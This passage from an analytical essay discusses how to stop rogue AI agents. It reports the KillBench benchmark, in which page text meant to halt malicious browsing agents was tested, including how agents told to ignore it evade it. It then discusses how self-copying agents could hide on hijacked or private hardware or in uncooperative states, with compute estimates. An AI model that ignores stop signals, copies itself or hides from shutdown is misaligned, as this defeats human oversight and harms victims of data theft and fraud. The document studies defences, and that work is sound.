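Website owners can also put text on their own pages meant to stop malicious agents that read it. In *Can We Stop Malicious AI?*, Lee, Kim and Park (2026) built a benchmark called KillBench to test this. They gave agents 550 malicious prompts for tasks such as collecting personal data or looking for security holes in a website, and inserted the text into the second page each agent visited. They tried a direct command, a legal notice, a computer-optimized string of characters, and a text refined by an automated trial-and-error search.

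The table shows the share of malicious agents that stopped as soon as they read the text, excluding those that had already refused the task. The last column comes from 250 harmless tasks, which the researchers ran only on GPT-5.2.

| Text on the page | Malicious agents that stopped, average | A model with its safety training removed | Harmless tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Not applicable | Not applicable | 78.7% |
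| Refined by automated search | 47.1% | 39.5% | 22.0% |
| Direct command | 46.3% | 36.4% | 0.8% |
| Legal notice | 22.6% | 0.2% | 1.6% |
| Optimized characters | 3.7% | 0% | 48.4% |

The best single result was 98%, for a version of Grok-4.3 that could also see images, but the average over all the texts was 46% for GPT-5.2 and only 9% for Google's open-weight Gemma 4. When the agents were instructed to ignore such texts, even the best text stopped only 16%. That figure is probably the most relevant, because a rogue agent could give its copies the same instruction, and the copies that ignored the text would be the ones that went on to spread.

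The effective texts stopped honest agents too. A shop that put the direct command on every page would turn away almost every customer who sent an AI to buy something. Lee and colleagues suggest using the text only on sensitive pages, such as account settings or payments. A cloud company might try it on the page where customers order GPUs.

These rates are upper limits, because the researchers made sure every agent read the text. They tested only agents that browse the web, ran each combination once, and did not measure whether the agents had caused harm. An agent that breaks into a server through a command line may never open the page. An agent that reads the text and stops has only given up a task, and it still controls the machine it runs on.

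### Hardware that no company will switch off

The hardest agents to cut off are those on hijacked machines, on privately owned hardware, or in a country that refuses to help. On a hijacked machine, the owner and the internet provider still have the authority to act once somebody tells them. If a person bought the hardware for the agent, police can seize it with a warrant, provided they can find it. Barnett, Scher and Abecassis suggest tracing an agent by its internet address or by detecting text that an AI wrote, but they think this could be "very difficult or effectively impossible".

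The agent would not need much room to hide. The weights of a top open model take up about one terabyte, according to Barnett, so the weights alone would fill 13 H100s with 80 gigabytes of memory each. In practice, that means two servers with eight GPUs each. At full load they draw about 20 kilowatts, roughly as much as sixteen American homes use on average, which would not stand out in an office building. A smaller model with 27 billion parameters, compressed to half a byte each, takes about 13.5 gigabytes and fits on a good gaming card.

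| Hidden hardware | What it could run at once |
|---|---|
| One gaming PC with a 24-gigabyte card | One compressed copy of a 27-billion-parameter model |
| Two servers with eight H100s each | One copy of a top open model |
| 760 H100s | 47 copies of a top open model |
| A million TV boxes in groups of fifteen | About 67,000 copies of a 26-billion-parameter model, each producing 0.39 tokens a second |

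The gaming PC could run a compressed version of the model that broke into a third of Palisade's easy targets and copied itself there. The million TV boxes would together produce about 26,000 tokens a second. Hutchins puts the speed of leading models at 30 to 400 tokens a second, so the boxes would produce as much text as 65 to 870 of them, but from a weaker model and with each copy working extremely slowly. The table also understates what the servers could do, because one copy of a model can handle many tasks at once.

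Defenders would still have far more computing power. A single cluster of 100,000 GPUs, which Barnett says may be needed to train a frontier model, could run about 6,250 copies of the same top open model. An agent confined to a few hundred hidden GPUs could steal data, commit fraud and keep breaking into neglected machines for years, but it would struggle to outgrow the companies and governments looking for it.

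A country that refuses to cooperate could leave an agent with much more hardware. Other governments could stop selling the country chips, block payments and filter traffic from the servers involved. Barnett thinks diplomatic or economic pressure might be enough if only a few such states had a lot of hardware, but smuggled chips are hard to count. Even a government that agreed to delete the agent couldn't prove it had done so, since nobody knows how to verify that every copy of a model is gone. However, other states could threaten a government that was deliberately protecting the agent, which they can't usefully do to the agent itself.

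Barnett recommends selling fewer AI chips directly to small buyers and instead giving them access through the cloud, where a company can close an account. That would make universities and small firms more dependent on a few large companies, and it would not recover chips already in private hands. Those chips will also become more useful. Barnett cites estimates that the compute needed to train a model of a given ability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. A training run that takes 10,000 GPUs today would need only 760 in a little over two years at the slowest rate, or in less than eight months at the fastest.
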